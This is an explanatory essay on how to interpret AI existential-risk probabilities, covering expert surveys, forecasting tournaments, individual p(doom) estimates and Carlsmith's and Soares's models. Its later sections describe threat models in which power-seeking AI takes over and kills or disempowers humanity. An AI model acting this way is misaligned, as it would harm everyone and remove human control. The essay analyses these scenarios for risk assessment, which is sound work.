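# Is AI existential risk a low-probability tail or a central estimate?

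## What "tail risk" and "central estimate" mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or another permanent loss on that scale. People who study it often put a percentage on it, and their estimates vary widely. One researcher says 5%, while another expects catastrophe if development continues as it is. Both call the risk serious and may want the same laws, but the first is describing an unlikely disaster and the second is forecasting one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 explainer for general readers, lists estimates from 10% to 99.99% and adds that no scientific method can settle the odds.

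"Tail risk" and "central estimate" are common labels for these two positions, but both are ambiguous. Distinguishing the meanings of each label removes some of the disagreement.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three endpoints: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may stay alive and prosperous but lose any real influence over the long-term course of events. An argument for one endpoint does not carry over to the others. Extinction in particular needs its own explanation, because people live in so many places and conditions that some might survive even an unprecedented disaster.

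A person's p(doom) is their degree of belief, expressed as a probability, that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It can't be calculated from past frequencies, as an insurer might calculate the risk of a house fire, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Each figure depends on the person's judgment of how fast AI will advance, how hard it will be to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how well institutions will respond.

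### Three meanings of "tail"

In statistics, the tails are the thin ends of a curve that shows how probable each possible value is. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which skilled forecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best AI model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Many of them thought any score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their forecasts. "Tail" in this sense describes what someone expected, so a poor forecaster will often see tail outcomes.

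Catastrophe is a yes-or-no event, so a forecast of it is a single probability rather than a distribution. Someone who calls it a tail risk probably means that it is unlikely.

People also use "tail" for a minority view. Experts who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 90% are at the far end of the range of expert answers, so theirs is a tail opinion even though they expect catastrophe. Dismissing AI catastrophe as a tail risk because few experts expect it relies on how many experts hold each view. That may be a good argument, but the minority may still have better reasons than the majority.

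Grey and Segerie rank AI harms by severity, from local harms, to "catastrophic" ones that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, to existential ones from which recovery is impossible. Extinction is at the extreme end of any such ranking, however likely it is. The worst outcome can also be the most likely one, as death is for some hospital patients.

"Central estimate" has a similar problem, because it can mean either the middle of a set of answers or the outcome that someone thinks most likely. For example, a familiar result from surveys of AI researchers is that the median expert gives AI doom a 5% probability. That figure is a central estimate in the first sense, but the median expert still thinks doom is unlikely. One newspaper could truthfully report that the central estimate of AI doom is 5%, and another that the typical expert regards it as a tail risk,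 but the survey result wouldn't support a report that the typical expert expects doom.

### Ten invented answers

Suppose ten people estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. They answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 40 and 90%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers, 168, divided by ten, which is 16.8%. Eight of the ten people consider catastrophe unlikely. One, at 90%, considers it the most likely outcome. The person at 40% thinks catastrophe will probably not happen but would hardly call it a tail risk.

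The gap between the 5% median and the 16.8% mean comes mostly from one answer of 90%. Without it, the mean falls to 8.7% and the median stays at 5%. The answer nearest to 16.8% was 10%, so a headline that experts "put the risk at 17%" would not match any expert's answer.

The mean is still useful. Someone who gives each of the ten an equal chance of being right should average their estimates and adopt 16.8% as a personal probability, although more than half of that figure would come from the one person who expects catastrophe. The median shows what a typical member of the group thinks. A reader who sees only one of the two numbers cannot tell whether a group mostly agrees on a small risk or contains a few people who are very worried.

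### How small is a tail?

Other fields have had to attach numbers to words like "unlikely". Statisticians have a 5% convention, which *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar) discusses for the American Statistical Association. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the likelihood scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives bands for national emergencies, and *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives limits for aircraft.

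| Scale | What the number measures | Marks on the scale | Where 5% falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance convention (Wasserstein and Lazar) | Chance of data at least this extreme, if a stated model holds | 5% or less counts as "significant" | On the line |
| Climate assessment (Mastrandrea and colleagues) | Chance of an outcome | Unlikely 0–33%, very unlikely 0–10%, exceptionally unlikely 0–1% | "Very unlikely" |
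| National emergencies (UK government) | Chance within five years, or two for malicious acts | Under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, over 25% | Edge of the second-highest band |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure (FAA) | Average chance per flight hour | About 1 in a billion or less | Far above the limit |

The 5% threshold for statistical significance is the best-known convention and the least relevant. It concerns how surprising some data would be under a given hypothesis, and Wasserstein and Lazar stress that this is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p(doom) of 5% is a probability that something will happen, so the two share only a number. The threshold also has little justification. It dates from the 1920s, when it was adopted as a convenient cutoff, close to two standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It has persisted, according to the statistician George Cobb, because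 colleges teach it for use in journals, and people use it because colleges taught it. When reformers later proposed a stricter threshold, critics called it just as arbitrary (Matthews, 2026, *The ASA p-value statement 10 years on*).

The climate scale does describe probabilities of outcomes. Its categories overlap, so a 1% chance is "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as well as "exceptionally unlikely", and an optional further term, "extremely unlikely", covers 0–5%. On this scale, someone with a p(doom) of 5% thinks doom is "very unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues still ask report authors to cover the tails, because unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal when they are large, lasting or irreversible. They also warn that wording affects how people react to a probability. For example, people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

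British emergency planners describe the same range of numbers differently. The 2026 guide puts the likelihood of a future pandemic at 5–25% over five years and labels it "High". In an earlier edition, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the label for 5–25% was "highly unlikely". Both labels make sense, because a one-in-ten chance is low on a scale that runs to certainty but high among national disasters. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register explains that the top band starts at only 25% because every risk in the underlying assessment is relatively unlikely. Planners also leave out the far tail by preparing for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The guide classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, which the government assesses by a separate method.

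In aviation engineering, the acceptable risk of a failure depends on the harm it would do. The FAA guidance allows a failure that causes passengers some discomfort to occur about once in a thousand flight hours. The limit is about once in ten million hours for a failure that seriously injures or kills a small number of people. For one that kills several people and usually destroys the airplane, the limit is about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. An airplane that flew 100,000 hours with one such failure condition right at the limit would face a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster from it, and a five percent chance is 500 times as high.

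The comparison is loose because the aviation limit applies to each failure condition separately, and to machines whose parts engineers can test to destruction. Still, it helps distinguish whether an outcome is unlikely from whether it is unlikely enough to accept, which the term "tail risk" conflates. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) observes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction by even 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone alive.

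There is no official threshold for where the tail of p(doom) ends. A 5% chance is fairly called "unlikely" on the climate scale, and above 50% catastrophe is the most likely outcome, but neither "tail risk" nor "central estimate" fits the wide range in between. Gowers mentions a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years, a view he says is not extreme in some circles. That counts as "unlikely" on the climate scale, but few people who believed it would call it a tail risk.

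### Period, outcome and assumptions

Two people may disagree even if both say "10%", or agree even if one says "10%" and the other says "20%". Grey and Segerie give three reasons: many people don't say what period their estimate covers, they use "doom" for different outcomes, and the figures depend heavily on assumptions.

The period that a probability covers is easily lost when the figure is repeated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the sentence and a few lines later restates it as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over a decade would be about 4% over four years and about 65% over a century. The same yearly risk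 could therefore pass for a tail risk or for the expected outcome, depending on the period the speaker chooses. Similarly, 5% spread evenly over a century comes to roughly 0.26% in any five years, which would drop it to the second-lowest band of the British register. The actual risk may not be constant, and many researchers expect it to climb once AI matches human abilities across the board.

Estimates differ just as much in the outcomes they cover. Gowers counts only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Since extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, a person's probability for extinction can't be higher than their probability for existential catastrophe, and it may be much lower. Some estimates also include causes other than AI. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a mean forecast of 5% for human extinction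 or near-extinction by 2100 on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, as of March 2026. That forecast covers all causes, and AI accounts for about 3 of the 5 percentage points.

A risk estimate can depend on whether it is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming that another has happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds AI far more capable than humans this century, a 20% chance of catastrophe if so, and no chance otherwise. The forecaster would put the risk at 20% assuming such AI is built, but at 10% for the century as a whole, which is 50% of 20%.

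"If development continues as it is" is a condition of this kind. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 80% on the present course and 5% if the world changes course, and see a 40% chance that the present course holds. The overall probability is then 0.4 × 80% plus 0.6 × 5%, or 35%. This person expects catastrophe if nothing changes, but also thinks it will probably not happen. When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell climate scientists to judge the cause and the effect separately and report both. A p(doom) given alone omits both, so a listener who hears 35% cannot tell whether the speaker trusts the technology or expects a change of course.

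## What surveys and forecasting tournaments found

Most reports that AI researchers see a 5% chance of doom go back to one series of surveys, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the middle two. In 2022 they invited a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 they emailed every author from six venues whose address they could find. About 18,500 of those emails arrived, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The team offered $50 for a survey of about 15 minutes, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

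AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in June 2026, so the latest published answers date from October 2023. AI systems have become much more capable since then, and researchers may now think the risk is higher or lower than they did.

### Four questions about catastrophe

Nearly all respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

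Later in the survey, each respondent got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about this outcome being caused by future advances in AI, the second was about it being caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third was the same as the first but with a limit of 100 years. None of the three included an instruction to assume HLMI.

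| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

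The median on the "extremely bad" question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two rounds, but the means on the two direct questions asked in both rounds hardly moved, so the fall may not mean that researchers had become less worried. An outside survey in 2019 of authors from the same two conferences, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median of only 2% for the "extremely bad" outcome.

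*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that 3% of respondents in 2016 and 9% in 2022 gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 50% or more. In 2023, only one in ten gave it 25% or more. Answers to the direct questions were higher. On the question about losing control of AI, at least a quarter of respondents gave 29% or more. The mean answer was 19.4%, so at most 39% could have given 50% or more, even if everyone else had answered zero. On every version of the question, therefore, only a minority expect catastrophe. Grace also warns that a median of 5% is often misread as meaning that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

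The four sets of answers aren't quite consistent. Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the people who were asked the narrower question gave the higher median. The "extremely bad" category arguably covers more outcomes than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had to assume HLMI, so its mean should have been the highest of the four, but it was the lowest. Perhaps naming a cause makes catastrophe easier to imagine, while dividing 100% among five outcomes leads people to assign less to the worst one.

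Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047, but didn't give the same chance to machines being able to do every occupation until 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence that their respondents are not accurate forecasters. By that standard, the difference between 5% and 10% is too small to mean much.

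### Who answered, and who didn't

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation and suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. Grace's team had looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and the results partly supported her. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. This made little difference to the result, because 59% of the highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, against 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among respondents with 20 or more years in their current field.

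A more serious worry is that people alarmed about AI were the most eager to take part. Grace's best reply, in the AI Impacts FAQ, is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% on the direct questions. For some of them, the subject had only come up in conversation a few times, so concern about AI is unlikely to have driven them to respond. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%.

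That reply does not cover well-informed sceptics who stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, objecting that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. In 2024 Grace asked non-respondents for their reasons. Only twelve replied, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace thinks at most perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away for reasons like this.

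As a rough calculation, suppose 10% of non-respondents are sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and the other 90% resemble the respondents. About 53% of everyone invited would then be at 5% or above on the "extremely bad" question, and the median would still be 5%. If sceptics made up more than about one in six non-respondents, the median would fall below 5%. Two out of twelve is one in six, but twelve people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The survey is good evidence that a large share of AI researchers put the risk at a few percent or more, and weaker evidence that the median estimate is 5% rather than 3%.

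### What the respondents had in mind

Dietterich also objected to the assumption that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. This objection applies to the "extremely bad" question, whose answers are probabilities conditional on HLMI existing. But the three direct questions did not include that assumption and produced higher means, so the assumption can't explain why the results are alarming.

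Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that this vagueness draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Grace defends asking about extinction because it matters whether most researchers take the possibility seriously, but partly agrees that the questions were vague. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in written comments, and Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the probability they gave. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI "wiping out humanity" overstate the finding, because the 5% includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power over events.

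Dietterich also doubts that many respondents analyzed the risk carefully. Grace doesn't claim they did, and calls the answers rough estimates. Grace thinks the answers are mainly useful for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The surveys are good evidence against that idea, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

### Does "5%" mean 5%?

People who rarely use small probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported evidence of this from a side experiment to a 2022 forecasting tournament. They surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median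 dropped to about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

These were members of the public, not AI researchers or trained forecasters. Grace gives several reasons to think that the survey of researchers doesn't have the same problem. A researcher whose real guess was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. If 5% meant a tiny number, it would also be unclear what the many answers of 10%, 20% and 50% meant. Researchers who have thought more about the subject, and have presumably dealt with other small probabilities, give similar or higher figures. Grace also knows of only one experiment that has found the effect.

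The second of these arguments seems the strongest. The first is weaker than it looks, because someone can pick 5% to mean "unlikely" without rounding any particular number. But the lightning example may have misled people too, since a person who has just read about a 1-in-300,000 risk may take it as a hint about how large an answer to give. The experiment shows that untrained people have no stable probability of extinction in mind, and it gives no reason to prefer 1 in 15 million to 5%. Testing whether AI researchers' answers are more stable would require asking them in both formats.

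### Superforecasters against experts

The tournament had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the median general expert on existential risk gave 4.75%. There were few AI experts, and the 95% confidence interval around their median runs from 0.49% to 10%. These figures cover only extinction by 2100, so an AI expert who gives 3% may be no less worried than a survey respondent who gives 5% to extinction or disempowerment at any time.

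The participants then had four months and an incentive to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side shifted the other much. The two groups came from different circles. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap was even wider in a later exercise that deliberately paired people who disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

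Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

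The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, so they may also have misjudged how dangerous it could become when they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. However, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy and their view of long-run risk. Slow expectations for AI can explain only part of the gap between the groups, because someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 would still have had to consider the chance of a disaster in the 40 years after that. The scores remove much of the reason to trust the superforecasters over the experts on AI, but they don't show that the experts' 3% is right.

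### People who already worry about AI

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not just AI. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. At least a quarter of them said 50% or more, and nine said 70% or more.

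People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, so a high figure is to be expected. One commenter also complained that the guest list favoured a single school of thought within AI safety. More surprisingly, the typical answer even in this group was that catastrophe will probably not happen. Some attendees distinguished between the two outcomes in the question, extinction and permanent disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

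*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports much higher estimates from people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. They answered a version of Grace's first direct question before and after Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a nearly identically worded question in 2023. The Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers were conditional on that assumption, and the audience had chosen to attend. Still, a gap this size shows that a p(doom) figure means little without a description of who gave it.

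Experts who know the arguments better also tend to be more concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field infers that unfamiliarity contributes to scepticism, but it could just as well be that worry leads people to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

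### A survey about worries

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), at University College London (UCL), object to asking researchers for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, given in June and July 2024. The team published a report on the survey in 2025 and the paper in March 2026.

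O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 people's open-ended answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. The researchers present this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy.

The figure depends somewhat on how the team defined its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. An answer could belong to up to three categories, so the three together cover between 4% and 8.4% of respondents.

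Whatever the right total, it doesn't measure the probability of catastrophe or the share of researchers who think one is likely, because each person could name only one worry. People choose a worry by weighing how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and whether they see it in their own work. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation because it is already happening, while another who gives extinction a 0.1% chance may name it because nothing else would be as bad.

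Grace's respondents answered both kinds of question, and their answers show the same combination. Of the eleven possible harms they were asked about, the spread of false information concerned the most respondents, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, much as 87% of the UCL respondents thought AI's benefits at least balance its risks. Yet 48% of the optimists in Grace's survey also gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%.

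## Individual estimates and the reasoning behind them

The surveys collected thousands of probabilities but very little reasoning. Some people who publish their own estimates also explain them, and their explanations show how careful people can arrive at figures as different as 1% and more than 90%.

Many of the best-known estimates circulate second-hand. Two Axios articles, including *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, relay estimates from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and AMI Labs founder Yann LeCun. Others wrote down their own, including Hubinger; Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026; and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who run the website AI Optimists, gave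 the lowest number.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | None reported | Reported 2026 |
| Soares | Over 90% | "Ruin" from misaligned AI | "Our lifetimes" | July 2022 |
| Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 2023 |
| Christiano | 22% | AI takeover | None given | 2023 |
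| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 2025 |
| Musk | About 20% | "Doom", undefined | None reported | Reported 2026 |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None reported | Reported 2026 |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | 10 years | September 2026 |
| Pope and Belrose | 1% | Human extinction | None reported | 2023 |
| LeCun | No number | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None reported | Reported 2026 |

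Only Hinton, Hubinger, and Pope and Belrose estimate the probability of extinction itself. The other estimates cover broader outcomes or leave "doom" undefined. Only Yampolskiy and Soares clearly expect catastrophe, though Christiano's 46% is close to even odds.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Christiano warns that his answer to the same question might be 50% one day and 33% another. The figures can still distinguish someone who finds catastrophe unlikely from someone who expects it, but a difference between 10% and 20% means little.

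### Takeover, death and extinction

In 2023, Christiano gave four estimates that a journalist could fairly report as his p(doom), each for a different set of outcomes. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, meaning a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. He put the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%. The chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI was 20%, which includes other causes such as a more destructive war. His highest estimate, 46%, also includes futures in which people survive but create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments.

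In September 2026, Christiano said he expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if someone built it without more robust alignment, according to Axios. This is a central estimate, but only for cases where that condition holds.

In a 2026 online discussion, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, about what would follow a takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Multiplying the two estimates gives about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that causes extinction.

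Greenblatt's 9% is the chance that AI takes over by about 2036 and that the takeover leaves no humans alive by about 2336, since he counts any extinction it causes in the following 300 years. He expects most deaths to come within a few years of a takeover, but thinks full extinction could take much longer. He also expects a takeover to kill about half of the people now living, on average. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% gives an expected loss of about 17.5% of humanity.

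Greenblatt's 25% estimate depends on how few resources an AI would need to spare people. An AI with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping them alive would take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually control, so even a faint preference for doing so might be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a motive at 85%, and the chance that it would fail to protect people at about 20%, perhaps because rival AIs were racing one another. After some adjustments, he puts extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. Killing for its own sake adds about 4 percentage points, and killing to gain or keep power adds roughly 5.

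One reader replied that AI would have at most a 10–15% chance of caring about humans even a little. On that view, at least 85% of takeovers would end in extinction, and Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would imply a 30% risk of extinction rather than 9%.

### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reached a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2070. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence.

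Twelve reviewers responded with their own estimates. Soares's estimate, given in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), was at one extreme, and the philosopher David Thorstad's was at the other.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 20% |
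| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 30% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** | **0.00002%** |

Carlsmith considered four of the six steps more likely than not, and gave none of them less than 40%. Multiplying the six probabilities still gives only 5%, because each uncertain step lowers the result. He expected testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and early failures to prompt corrections. He also thought that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of disempowering humanity.

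Carlsmith had limited confidence in the 5% estimate. Low and high guesses for the steps produced totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps. Treating the first two steps as certain would nearly account for the change, since the probabilities of the other four multiply to about 10%. Those two steps look much more likely now than they did in 2021, because companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Someone who still accepts Carlsmith's other four numbers should therefore put the risk at close to 10%.

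The twelve reviewers worked through the same six steps, but their overall estimates varied widely, with a median of just under 3% and a mean of about 17%.

### Catastrophe as the default

Soares thinks Carlsmith's approach has the problem backwards. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argues that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that avoiding ruin requires many things to go right. He wrote the post partly for people who thought he was warning of a small chance of enormous harm, a reading he rejects.

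His list has three parts. First, some leading organization must have a workable plan for using advanced AI to stop others from destroying the world, and enough time to carry it out. Second, researchers must foresee every lethal problem, doing much of the work before they have a dangerous system to study. Third, the organization must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep its technology from leaking. If all of these are necessary, failing at any one is enough for catastrophe. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that AI could surpass humans through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical skill.

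Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, shares Soares's pessimism, and both think estimates like Carlsmith's make an error that Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about a 50% chance, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky suggests that Silver judged the later stages by what he believed in 2015, instead of imagining what he would believe after seeing Trump get through the earlier ones.

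Fear of overconfidence makes the mistake worse. Arbital's reference page *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets later gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination. That required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then prevailing at the convention. A forecaster who refuses to assign probabilities that high can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages.

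Dependence between steps can greatly change the estimated chance of catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe requires six independent steps, each with a 50% chance. The chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Now suppose that one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, affects every step. The world is equally likely to be dangerous, in which case each step is 90% likely, or safe, in which case each is 10% likely. Any single step still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all six is now ½(0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶), or about 27%. If the first step happens, the second becomes 82% likely, and if both happen, the third becomes 89% likely, because each step that happens is evidence that the world is dangerous.

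The same arithmetic weakens Soares's argument. If survival requires six independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, catastrophe is 98.4% likely. If all six instead depend on whether institutions are competent, as before, the chance of catastrophe falls to 73%. Dependence makes both calculations less extreme, but their results still differ.

Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their individual probabilities. He would change his mind most if he saw evidence that humanity will become much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. He doubts it will, and cites the US government's response to COVID-19. He assigns no probabilities to the individual requirements, which makes his 90% harder to check than Carlsmith's 5%.

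Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional on the earlier steps, so the question is whether he raised the later ones enough. In his replies to Soares, he said he was considering a higher number for the fifth step, because disempowerment might be likely in a world where AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. But he had warned in the report that a single overall forecast can hide how many things must happen, and that some outcomes do require a long chain of events. Soares got 77% from a three-step version of the argument and 69% from six steps, and he took the gap as a sign that he too had adjusted too little.

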